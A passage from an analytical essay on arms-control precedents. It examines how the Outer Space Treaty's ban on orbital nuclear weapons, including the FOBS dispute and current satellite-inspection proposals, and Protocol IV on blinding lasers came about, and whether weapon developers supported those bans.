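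The U.S. State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, a report from this period, shows how much the restraint depended on military value. Its committee of 20 officials advised against deploying weapons of mass destruction in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained, but wanted research on them to continue. They thought the government should reconsider if somebody invented a weapon that promised to change the military situation radically in America's favour and no binding agreement stood in the way. They did not foresee such an invention.

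The two governments turned the declaration into a treaty in 1966. Neither asked for access to satellites in orbit. American negotiators were instructed to abandon the talks if such access became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but warned that the United States could not verify whether there were weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Johnson administration answered that it did not need to find every weapon. An official paper of December 1966 explained that "a single weapon in space would not upset" the strategic balance, and that a state could hardly conceal the large number needed to do so.

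Leaders signed the treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none, whereas the test ban had passed the Senate only after endorsements, safeguards and a public fight among physicists. The Outer Space Treaty took effect on 10 October 1967. It had 118 parties by August 2026, according to Secure World Foundation (2026), a research group that promotes the sustainable use of space.

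### What Article IV covers

The parties promise in Article IV "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to install such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or to station them in space in any other way. The article's second paragraph forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies.

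The treaty does not define the verbs "place", "install" and "station", though much of its scope depends on them. Louisa Handel-Mazzetti, a space lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) that states have taken these words to imply some permanence. On that reading, the treaty does not ban nuclear missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target. Both superpowers were already prepared to use such missiles in a war and had no intention of giving them up.

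| Activity | Position under Article IV |
|---|---|
| Keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit | Banned, even if nobody detonates it |
| Sending a nuclear missile through space | Allowed |
| Sending a nuclear weapon around part of an orbit | Disputed, though Washington treated it as allowed |
| Keeping a conventional weapon in orbit | Allowed |
| Firing an anti-satellite missile from the ground | Allowed |
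| Building a nuclear-armed satellite and storing it on Earth | Allowed, on the American reading of 1967 |

Even where Article IV is silent, Article III requires states to follow international law in space, including the UN Charter's limits on force.

The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction" either. A 1948 UN definition covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable destructive effect. Handel-Mazzetti applies the phrase to a weapon that intelligence services reportedly suspect Russia of developing, which would scatter hundreds of thousands of dense pellets through the orbits of Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX. She argues that Article IV should cover the pellets if they are stationed in orbit, because they could make a whole orbital region unusable. This is a bold reading, since the pellets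 would destroy satellites rather than kill people in large numbers, as the weapons named in the 1948 definition do.

The Joint Chiefs had wanted the 1963 declaration to leave room for nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit, which they might have argued were not weapons of mass destruction. Article IV closed this loophole by naming nuclear weapons separately. In June 1967 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon planned such a missile defence, and State Department lawyers concluded that it would violate the treaty. This is a small piece of evidence that the ban restricted something an armed service wanted.

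The treaty's largest omission is a procedure for inspecting satellites, although parties may visit one another's facilities on the Moon by arrangement and may ask to watch launches. Johnson's officials therefore argued that anyone could look at a satellite from close by, as long as this caused no harmful interference. They added that putting a nuclear bomb in orbit would not be a peaceful activity, so the bomb's owner could not claim the treaty's protection against interference.

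### What physicists did

The 2015 letter says that most physicists supported this treaty, but it cites no source and mentions no poll or petition. Porteous and The Space Review both tell the treaty's history from government files, and they don't mention a poll or petition either. Their accounts are about presidents, diplomats, lawyers and officers. Pauling's huge petition of scientists in the same period was about nuclear tests. The letter's claim is therefore a plausible guess with no measurement to support it.

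*Introduction to Outer Space* (1958), a guide for general readers by the President's Science Advisory Committee, rejected the idea of using satellites to carry bombs. It explained that a bomb released from a satellite does not fall, and that launching a weapon from a moving platform on the far side of the world is worse than launching it from a base on the ground.

The advisers had rejected the weapon, however, and had not called for a treaty. Kennedy's committee opposed a ban in 1962, even though orbital bombs had so few advantages, because its members worried about how a ban would affect spy satellites. People who consider a weapon useless may still have other reasons to oppose a ban on it.

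John Foster, the former Livermore director who had opposed the test ban, was the Pentagon's head of research by 1967. He wrote one of the memoranda that prepared officials for questions from Congress about the Outer Space Treaty. He was confident that the United States could detect satellites as they were launched, but he cautioned that it might never identify a bomb disguised as something else. Foster wrote the memorandum as part of his job, so it is weak evidence of what he personally wanted. Still, the treaty did not restrict his old laboratory, which could go on designing warheads for missiles.

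Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government on weapons for decades, later gave a general reason for the lack of interest, writing in *Space weapons* that the poor performance of early space weapons "made it rather difficult to identify useful military missions for them". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* similarly describes the treaty's military clauses as a way for the superpowers to rule out unattractive kinds of competition.

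Scientists may have influenced the treaty by persuading officials that orbital bombs were poor weapons, though it is hard to say how much persuading officials needed. The turning points on record are Kennedy's decision to drop inspection and Garthoff's conversation with Usachev. The treaty gives only loose support to the first premise of the argument from the physicists' example, and almost none to the second, that developers' support helped bring about the ban.

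### The Soviet weapon that flew part of an orbit

The treaty's first difficult case came less than a month after it took effect. On 3 November 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union had been testing a "fractional orbital bombardment system", or FOBS. A modified R-36 missile would put a warhead of two to three megatons into a low orbit over the southern hemisphere. Before the warhead completed an orbit, a rocket would slow it so that it fell on the United States from the south, avoiding the radars that faced the North Pole.

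McNamara argued that the tests did not violate Article IV because the test vehicles carried no nuclear warhead and came down before completing an orbit, and because the treaty banned only placing such a weapon in orbit, not developing one.

McNamara's point about warheads was strong, but his point about incomplete orbits was not, because an object that needs a braking rocket to come down is already in orbit, even if only briefly. State Department officials, whom he had not warned, protested internally that nothing in the treaty limited it to full orbits, and the Washington Post found out about the dispute. Some members of Congress thought the Soviets had broken the treaty, and allied governments raised concerns in private.

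The administration overruled the objectors. The State Department then went further than McNamara, reasoning that even a test with a live warhead would have been permissible because the treaty was meant to cover bombs stationed in orbit for longer. The Space Review attributes this generous interpretation mainly to Johnson's need for Soviet cooperation to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he considered far more important. Stein adds that the Soviet system was too inaccurate to threaten the American nuclear deterrent, so Washington could overlook it.

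The Soviet Union kept the system in service until 1983 but never put a live warhead in orbit. Later weapons have benefited from the precedent it set. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travelled around the world before descending, and Stein thinks Chinese engineers may be close to making orbital bombardment accurate. In May 2026 Russia successfully tested its Sarmat missile, which can also attack by the southern route. When President Putin presented Sarmat in 2018, the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not mention Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

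Opinions differ on how much the Outer Space Treaty helped keep bombs out of orbit. Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* gives the test ban more credit for reducing the threat of a nuclear arms race there. This is plausible, because armies are reluctant to rely on weapons they cannot test where they would use them. Perhaps neither treaty mattered much and missiles were simply better. The Soviet Union built a system that could use orbit but did not station weapons there, which is consistent with some restraint. But a missile in a silo was easier to control, so Soviet generals might have made the same choice without a treaty.

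### The alleged Russian satellite

The military argument has changed since 1967. A weapon that cannot reliably hit a missile silo can still destroy satellites, and there are now many more of them. SpaceX had 7,852 Starlink satellites in steady operation in March 2026. The network would keep working after losing a fraction of them, and an attacker with ordinary anti-satellite missiles would have to shoot them down one at a time, whereas a nuclear explosion could disable them together.

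In November 2026, physicists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton modelled a one-megaton nuclear explosion 300 miles above the South Atlantic. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) reports their finding that it could disable about 98 per cent of the modelled satellites within a week. With so many unable to manoeuvre, there would be about 20 collisions over two years. These estimates are uncertain because the behaviour of trapped radiation is hard to predict, as Starfish Prime showed.

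Stein examined articles in *Military Thought*, a journal linked to the Russian defence ministry, and found officers arguing that Western commercial satellites are legitimate targets because Ukraine's forces use them. The officers suggest lasers, jamming and precision strikes. A nuclear weapon in orbit would go beyond what they discuss in print. Stein thinks American plans for missile interceptors in space give Moscow another reason to want such a weapon.

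In February 2022 Russia launched Kosmos 2553, which it describes as a surveillance satellite, into an orbit 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is intense and few other satellites operate. In 2024 the United States alleged that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon and that Kosmos 2553 was testing components for it. Putin denied any such plan. In April 2024 the United States and Japan put forward a Security Council resolution to reaffirm the ban in Article IV. Russia vetoed it and China abstained. Both had wanted the text to cover every kind of weapon in space. Article IV still binds Russia despite the veto, but the vote was odd given Russia's stated support for the ban.

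The latest allegation is more specific. On 23 November 2026, the broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services had warned about a satellite named Sputnik-S. According to the reports, the satellite carries a nuclear explosive, has been stored fully built near Moscow for several years, and could be launched within 60 days. The German military's Space Command thinks a launch is possible before the end of December.

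It is not clear how confident the intelligence analysts were. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, compared the German stories and found three versions of the central claim: that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. These are very different forecasts. Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, reports that in June the head of Germany's Space Command, Michael Traut, had spoken only of a "suspicion that Russia may be working on technology" for this purpose.

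Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded propaganda and said Russia strictly observes the Outer Space Treaty. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hardly worth taking them seriously."

Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russia's nuclear forces, is also unconvinced. He told Newsweek that the evidence that anything nuclear is planned is "extremely thin and I am being generous here." According to him, American officials eventually said that Kosmos 2553 carried nothing nuclear, and the Sputnik-S story is an old one about a second satellite that fell behind schedule. He also doubts that such a weapon makes military sense, because an explosion would do indiscriminate damage and even a state that wanted one would have better options than keeping the weapon in orbit. A missile launched from the ground could carry the same warhead to the same altitude without breaching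 Article IV beforehand.

That last objection is good, but it assumes Russia would want to hide the weapon until it was needed. A bomb already in orbit might serve as a threat. As of 1 December, no one had reported a launch.

A launch would be the first known breach of Article IV, and it would suggest that the ban had lasted only while orbital nuclear weapons were of little use. If the German reports are right, however, Russia has kept a finished weapon on the ground for several years. It may have done so out of respect for the treaty, because of technical delays, or because an explosion would harm Russian and Chinese satellites.

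### How to inspect a satellite

In 1966 the Johnson administration could tolerate a bomb it failed to find, because one bomb would not change the strategic balance. That reasoning no longer works if one bomb can disable most satellites in low orbit. Inspectors now must be able to find a single warhead, possibly hidden among thousands of commercial satellites.

In the 1960s, the United States considered building a satellite to inspect other spacecraft. The Program 922 satellite would have flown close to suspicious spacecraft, perhaps with detectors for nuclear material, but the program lost its funding during the Vietnam War and the satellite never flew. When asked whether astronauts could carry out the inspections, NASA pointed out that a satellite might contain booby traps.

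Danagoulian has proposed a detector that needs no cooperation from the satellite's owner. It relies on the fast protons naturally present in the inner Van Allen belt, where Kosmos 2553 orbits. When these protons strike the heavy uranium casing of a thermonuclear weapon, they knock out neutrons. An ordinary satellite, made mostly of aluminium and plastics, gives off very few. A small inspector satellite would fly below the suspected satellite and count the neutrons coming from its direction.

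The expected number of recorded neutrons is

*N* = *R* × *t* × *A* / (4π*d*²) × *f*

where *R* is the number of neutrons that the weapon emits per hour (about 15 billion), *t* is the observation time in hours, *A* is the area of the detector (0.09 square metres), *d* is the distance in metres and *f* is the share of arriving neutrons that the detector records (about 0.4 per cent). From four kilometres away, this comes to roughly one neutron every day and a half. The expected number reaches five after 7.2 days, and the chance of recording at least one neutron is then 1 − *e*⁻⁵, or about 99 per cent. Very few stray neutrons would register in that time, so even one would be informative.

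Halving the distance quadruples the signal, and ten such detectors at one kilometre would need only about an hour. But an approach that close could cause a crisis. Danagoulian chose four kilometres because Russian satellites have already come about that close to Western ones without serious trouble. His calculations assume that the weapon has no shielding, but a state that meant to cheat would presumably add some. Lead and tungsten also give off neutrons when protons hit them. And the method depends on the intense radiation at an altitude of 2,000 kilometres, so it would be little use in the lower orbits where most satellites are.

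Huber's proposal of October 2026 is meant for those orbits. An inspector would aim a narrow beam of high-energy photons at each satellite. In a warhead, the photons would split uranium or plutonium nuclei and release neutrons. The explosive around the warhead's core would slow many of these neutrons, whereas a Starlink satellite with no warhead would emit only fast ones, so a detector could tell the two apart by the neutrons' speed. The beam would add less than one per cent to the radiation a satellite absorbs from its surroundings in five years.

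Huber simulated inspections of all 7,852 Starlink satellites over five years. Sixty-nine inspector satellites flying alongside their targets would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead. Checking a random tenth of the constellation would take 17 inspectors, but a state that hid five warheads would then face only a 37 per cent risk of discovery. Nobody has yet qualified the required laser for use in space. SpaceX and the US government would also have to let the inspectors approach, and Russia and China would have to do the same for their own satellites.

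Checking satellites before launch would avoid much of this difficulty, since inspectors could bring larger instruments and take their time. States used to refuse such checks because of their spy satellites, but Porteous notes that the United States no longer hides its reconnaissance agency. She suggests methods that could confirm that a satellite carries no warhead without revealing what else is on board. She also proposes that states give notice of harmless nuclear equipment, such as the radioactive batteries on some spacecraft, which might otherwise cause a false alarm.

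Officials and independent experts discussed these options in Geneva in May 2026. According to Secure World Foundation's summary of the meeting, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), they favoured combining launch-site inspections, short-notice inspections on request, close approaches in orbit, radiation detectors and commercial tracking data, and advised against reopening the treaty. They also warned that verification would not remove a state's reasons for wanting the weapon, and recommended tougher satellites and quick replacements so that a nuclear explosion would achieve less.

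Another report from the same organisers, published on the day of the German stories, concludes that verification is feasible but that progress will probably be slow. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, suggests that the United States, Russia and China discuss verification in the talks on nuclear risk that they recently agreed to hold.

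## The ban on blinding lasers

The 2015 letter's other precedent is Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers. When governments negotiated it in 1995, a Chinese company was advertising a laser for injuring soldiers' eyes, and the US Army had just ordered a rifle-mounted laser that could do the same. Protocol IV is therefore a harder test of whether a ban can restrain armies than the Outer Space Treaty, which banned a weapon that few people wanted in 1967.

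### How a laser injures the eye

A laser's rays are almost parallel, so the eye focuses them as it would focus the light of a star, onto one tiny spot of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In the dark, the pupil opens to about 7 millimetres, and the spot may be only 20 micrometres (0.02 millimetres) across. The eye squeezes the light into a much smaller area, and the intensity rises by a factor of

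(7 / 0.02)² = 350² ≈ 120,000

Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a report by a New York campaign group, puts the factor at about 100,000 or more.

Only wavelengths between roughly 400 and 1,400 nanometres reach the retina, a range that includes visible light and the near infrared, which people cannot see. Many tanks carry a laser rangefinder, which measures distance by timing the reflection of a pulse. The most common type works at 1,064 nanometres, in the near infrared, so a soldier could lose part of his sight to a beam he could not see. Blinking would not protect him, because a pulse may last only 14 billionths of a second.

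A blinding laser burns the retina, and a very short pulse also produces a shock wave that can burst blood vessels. Blood may then spread through the eye and block vision far beyond the burn. Doctors cannot repair the damage. Binoculars increase the danger, since a pair that magnifies seven times can send up to 49 times as much light through the pupil. Goggles can filter out a known wavelength, but some lasers can switch to another.

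By the 1990s, accidents had shown that military lasers could damage people's eyesight. In one accident, a 19-year-old German was watching an American tank on manoeuvres at dusk, from about 25 metres away, when he saw a bright red flash and immediately lost some of the sight in both eyes.

A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm people's sight briefly without lasting harm, but the same device can blind at closer range. Drollette (2014), a former editor at a laser magazine, warned that a device bright enough to dazzle someone at 300 metres can cause permanent damage at 50. If a beam widens in proportion to the distance it has travelled, its light spreads over an area that grows with the square of that distance, so the light is (300 / 50)² = 36 times as intense at 50 metres as at 300. This figure is only approximate, because a real beam already has some width when it leaves the device and loses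 some of its light to dust and haze.

Dazzling someone with a laser is harder in daylight, because the eye has adapted to brightness and only a stronger beam will overwhelm it. Bengt Anderberg, a Swedish major general, and Myron Wolbarsht, an expert on laser injuries, thought it almost impossible to dazzle anyone by day without permanently damaging their eyes.

### The Red Cross meetings

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland tried again, with a draft resolution for the International Conference of the Red Cross that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal. They appealed to an old principle in the laws of war, which forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, even to enemy soldiers. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls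 in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in such lasers objected, while most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when they developed new weapons.

The ICRC began to follow the military press, found that several articles did describe work on blinding lasers, and called four meetings of experts.

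| Date | Who took part | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Technical and military laser experts, eye doctors, psychologists, lawyers | Whether armies would get such weapons and whether these would usually blind |
| May–June 1990 | Specialists in lasers and their effects on the eye | The technology and the injuries |
| November 1990 | Doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists | How blindness compares with other war wounds |
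| April 1991 | 37 officials from 22 countries, in a personal capacity, and some of the earlier scientists | Whether blinding was already illegal and whether a treaty was desirable |

The third meeting discussed the main argument for the weapon, that it is better to be blinded than killed. US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. They considered the injury more humane than those from comparable weapons, and pointed out that many ordinary wounds also last beyond the war.

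*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) gives the figures that opponents used in reply. Rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, so most soldiers blinded by a laser would probably have survived a bullet. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but blinded soldiers never do. Human Rights Watch added that an army would probably shoot at soldiers it had just blinded, in which case the laser would make killing easier instead of replacing it.

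The officials at the last meeting disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding, but the great majority favoured a new protocol to the CCW. Their governments were less interested. Many officials readily accepted that armies must spare civilians but struggled to accept limits on harm to soldiers in battle. The ICRC published the experts' findings as a book in 1993. A year later it published an eight-page brochure with a cover showing soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

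The campaign got its opportunity in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of public anger about landmines. Sweden pressed the other governments until they left room on the agenda for a new protocol. Preparatory talks first covered lasers in August 1994, and 12 of the 13 countries that spoke supported a ban on using them to blind. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate battlefield lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The conference seemed likely to operate by consensus, so the US objection alone could have stopped the ban.

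### Two weapons for sale

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco displayed the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant" among the main applications. The device stood on a tripod and weighed about 33 kilograms. Norinco claimed that it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, injure someone looking through a magnifying sight at up to five, and dazzle at ten. Since the intensity of a spreading beam falls with the square of distance, the light at the injury range for the naked eye is only about 11 to 25 times as intense as at the dazzling range.

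The American weapon was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optical equipment but, according to the US Army, it could also burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). The army planned to buy around 2,500, at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) described ten American laser weapon programmes, many previously unknown to the public. Doswald-Beck thinks news of the two weapons helped the campaign, because it convinced indifferent ministries that blinding lasers were imminent and would spread to many armies.

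Senator Patrick Leahy and the congressmen Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already asked President Clinton to support a protocol. Clinton replied in February that negotiations on lasers might distract from the more urgent problem of landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, because the three men were also leaders of the campaign against mines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding. By then the Pentagon was reviewing its policy. That January it had sent three experimental lasers to Somalia, where the American commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to dazzle anyone with them.

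On 31 August the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training versions. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had chosen the words to protect the LCMS, whose official targets were optical instruments. But on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol, Perry's deputy ordered the army to end the LCMS programme.

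According to Perry's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, the United States hoped to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon and wanted to lead by example. It also had a selfish reason, because American troops relied heavily on binoculars, rangefinders and other optics. A Marine Corps document warned that an enemy with lasers whose wavelength could be changed could make it unsafe for Marines to use their optics or even to look towards the enemy. Cheap, widely available blinding lasers would have taken away one of the US military's advantages.

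The Vienna conference opened on 25 September. China had said only that it wanted to concentrate on landmines, but at the first session on lasers its delegate said he was ready to negotiate. The laser text was largely complete by 5 October and the conference adopted it on 13 October, but the landmine talks broke down.

### Doctors, lawyers and the missing physicists

The first premise of the argument from the physicists' example is that most of the people able to make the weapon supported the ban. The people able to make blinding lasers were the physicists and engineers at companies such as Lockheed Sanders, which developed the LCMS, and at government laboratories such as Los Alamos. No survey recorded their views. Some of the weapon's advocates met every year at a classified conference called Lasers on the Modern Battlefield. At the 1994 meeting, Brigadier General Jack Nix said that the army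 must keep developing lasers and other advanced technologies.

Doswald-Beck lists the organisations that joined the ICRC's call for a ban, including the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union, two veterans' associations, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Social Responsibility. She also mentions several influential members of the Pugwash conferences. Her list includes no society of physicists or laser engineers, and neither Peters nor Arkin mentions one. Arkin was writing in the trade magazine *Laser Focus World*, so he would probably have mentioned it if laser physicists had taken a position as a profession.

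Some laser experts spoke up individually, but medicine was the profession that mobilised. The ICRC's book included Anderberg and Wolbarsht's paper "Blinding Lasers: The Nastiest Weapon?", which *The Protocol On "Blinding Laser Weapons"* (Carnahan and Robertson, 1996) cites. *Another weapon too far* (1995), an article in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, told eye doctors that they had a responsibility to document the technology, explain its effects and influence when armies might use it. Eye doctors knew what the weapon did and would have to treat its victims, but they did not build it. The letter's statement that most physicists supported this ban may still be true, since few people of any profession would have defended blinding in public, but there is no more evidence for it than for the same statement about the Outer Space Treaty.

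The second premise, that expert support helped bring about the ban, is more plausible if it covers experts in general. Experts at the meetings established that the energy and wavelengths needed to destroy an electronic sensor are similar to those that damage eyes, which made it hard to believe that an "anti-sensor" laser would be harmless to people. They also predicted in 1991 that the weapons would spread quickly, and the Norinco leaflet later supported this prediction. According to Human Rights Watch, none of the participants argued that such weapons were militarily essential.

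Expert findings alone had little effect, however, since the American position did not move between 1991 and early 1995. It changed within months of the Human Rights Watch report, the Norinco leaflet and the letters from Congress. Doswald-Beck, Peters and Arkin, who tell this story, may overrate the campaigners because they took part themselves, Doswald-Beck at the ICRC and the other two as consultants to Human Rights Watch. Perry's officials gave another reason for the change, saying that hardly anyone in the armed forces wanted to defend the weapon.

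### What Protocol IV forbids

Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether blinding is their only purpose in combat or one of several. The phrase comes from Perry's announcement, and in Vienna every delegation seemed to read it differently. The Americans said "specifically" would cover a weapon with several functions if blinding was one of them. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC's delegate argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and the negotiators agreed to write the American explanation into the text.

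The ban protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It does not mention people looking through binoculars or gunsights.

Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone, whether a government or an armed group. Austria pushed for this, pointing out that a party could otherwise supply them to a state outside the treaty that might use them. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate, and production stayed legal. The protocol does not restrict research, development or stockpiling either. In a final declaration, the parties recognised the need for "total prohibition", but they have never extended the protocol to achieve it.

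Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blinding when they use other lasers, including by training their troops. An earlier draft prohibited blinding people with laser beams as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers becoming victims of the weapon. The final wording places the duty on the state rather than the individual soldier.

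Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Negotiators added the last phrase in private consultations on the evening of 3 October. The phrase makes sense for a camera, because the beam destroys an electronic sensor with no eye behind it. With binoculars, the beam passes through the glass and burns the eye of the person using them. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could honestly call such an injury incidental. Arkin concluded that, under the letter of the law, the ban covered only lasers used against the naked eye.

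Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling. It equates serious disability with a visual acuity below 20/200, measured with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200. Read literally, the definition excludes a soldier who loses the sight of one eye. John Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against using an acuity threshold. Acuity measures blur, which suits diseases such as cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. The delegates kept the number because it was the only internationally recognised measure they had.

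The protocol has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints. Austria had proposed that parties consult one another about suspected problems, and India strongly supported the idea, but the negotiators ran out of time. Inspection would have been difficult in any case. Blinding lasers and rangefinders use similar wavelengths and power levels, so an inspector would have to work out what a device was for.

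The wording also left room for a narrow interpretation. In November 1995 a US Army legal memorandum suggested that the conference had made it illegal only to blind soldiers en masse, not to blind an individual enemy soldier. Leahy and Evans protested that this would make the protocol meaningless. In May 1996 Perry rejected the memorandum's reading and wrote that he had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

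### Dazzlers and laser incidents

Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998, and 109 states had joined by April 2018. The United States, Russia and China are all parties, although the United States did not ratify until 2009.

The ICRC said in a press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield for the first time since they banned exploding bullets in 1868. This is nearly right, but British warships carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s, reportedly during the Falklands War. American military medical analysts thought that lasers had probably injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War, possibly because Iraqi troops deliberately aimed them at people. However, no army had made blinding lasers standard equipment, so the ban was pre-emptive in the sense that matters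 for autonomous weapons.

After 1995 the two best-known weapons disappeared. The Pentagon ended the LCMS and several other programmes. By 1996 there were signs that Norinco had taken the ZM-87 off the market. Norinco made about 22 of them and had stopped production by 2000.

Some of the technology returned under the name "dazzlers". A day before the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned of an "explosion" of American dazzler programmes. It believed the Pentagon was modifying earlier blinding weapons, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. It also obtained a 1996 US intelligence report that described Russia as the world leader in blinding lasers. Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006) reported a newspaper's complaint that the ban had not stopped American development.

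Dazzlers have since become ordinary military equipment. British soldiers in Afghanistan used a green one with a range of 300 metres to warn people approaching checkpoints, and American forces used a more powerful type there and in Iraq. A serious argument for dazzlers is that the soldier's alternative is often to shoot. Manufacturers have tried to prevent permanent injuries. One American model, the LA9, has a built-in radar that cuts off the beam when someone comes within 41 metres. Protocol IV does not require such a device, though Article 2 gives armies a reason to want one.

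Ships' crews and soldiers have also kept pointing lasers at foreign pilots. In April 1997 Jack Daly, a US Navy lieutenant, suffered a retinal injury consistent with laser exposure while flying in a Canadian military helicopter near the Russian freighter *Kapitan Man*. Daly (1999) told Congress that states were exploiting the protocol's definition, which covers only permanent blindness. In 2003 North Korean troops reportedly aimed a ZM-87 at two American Apache helicopters.

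Most of the recent accusations concern China. In 2018 the Pentagon accused it of pointing lasers at American aircraft in Djibouti, where both countries have bases. In February 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded members of a Philippine crew with a laser, and in July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of targeting a German aircraft with one over the Red Sea. In November 2025 Britain said that a Russian ship, the *Yantar*, had directed lasers at air force pilots who were watching it. China and Russia denied wrongdoing. None of these accusations involved permanent blindness.

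### Whether anyone has broken the ban

*Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons for the Current Discussions* (2014), a memorandum to CCW delegates from the campaign group Mines Action Canada, claimed that the protocol had halted American and Chinese development of blinding lasers and that no one had used them in any conflict. The reports from the Iran–Iraq war cast doubt on the second claim, though they concern events before the ban. The stronger claim that no party has ever violated the protocol needs checking against the incidents since 1995.

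None of these incidents is a proven violation. Daly's injury came more than a year before the protocol took effect. North Korea has never joined the protocol. If its soldiers did have a ZM-87, a Chinese sale of the weapon would have broken the ban on transfers only if it took place after China joined. The CCW and its protocols apply to armed conflict, and the later incidents happened outside any war between the countries involved. Those incidents also involved temporary effects at most, and nobody has shown that the lasers were designed to blind permanently.

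Nobody has proved a violation of the ban, but violations would be hard to prove. No one inspects laser weapons, and a soldier whose retina bleeds after a flash may not know whether it came from a rangefinder or a weapon. The ban is also so narrow that a state can aim powerful lasers at people's eyes without clearly breaking it. Still, if armies had blinded many soldiers with lasers over the past thirty years, military hospitals would have noticed. The absence of such casualties is much better evidence that the ban has worked than the absence of proven violations.

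### What the ban cost

Even without a ban, armies might not have bought many of these weapons. The United States had spent an estimated $400 million on them over two decades without fully fielding any. It sent two types to the Gulf War in 1991 but never used them. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke or dust weakens the beam, and the operator often cannot tell whether he has hit anyone. Long-range guided weapons could serve most of the same purposes. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

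The major powers also kept the lasers they valued, so the ban took away little that their militaries were relying on. Britain and the United States insisted throughout the talks on protecting rangefinders and target designators, which guide bombs and shells. Dazzlers and laser weapons against optical equipment remained legal.

But states had not entirely rejected blinding lasers before they agreed to ban them. The US Army signed a production contract for the LCMS on 31 August 1995 and planned to acquire thousands more weapons. Norinco evidently expected to find customers. The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS five weeks later, although the exemption for optical equipment would probably have allowed the army to keep it, so the text of the protocol cannot explain the cancellation by itself. The campaign and the approaching conference had forced Perry to decide whether his country wanted to be known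 for blinding people, and the negotiations offered some hope that other states would hold back too.

Protocol IV thus supports the third premise, that the ban worked, for permanent blinding but not for lasers aimed at eyes in general. It probably prevented a modest number of sales at first, then made a larger market less likely by stigmatizing the weapon before armies depended on it. The stigma had little resistance to overcome within the armed forces. As late as July 1995, weeks before it ordered the LCMS, the US Army was still planning how its soldiers would use the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* later offered the protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) disputed that.

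## Lasers and missile defence in space: organised opposition without a lasting ban
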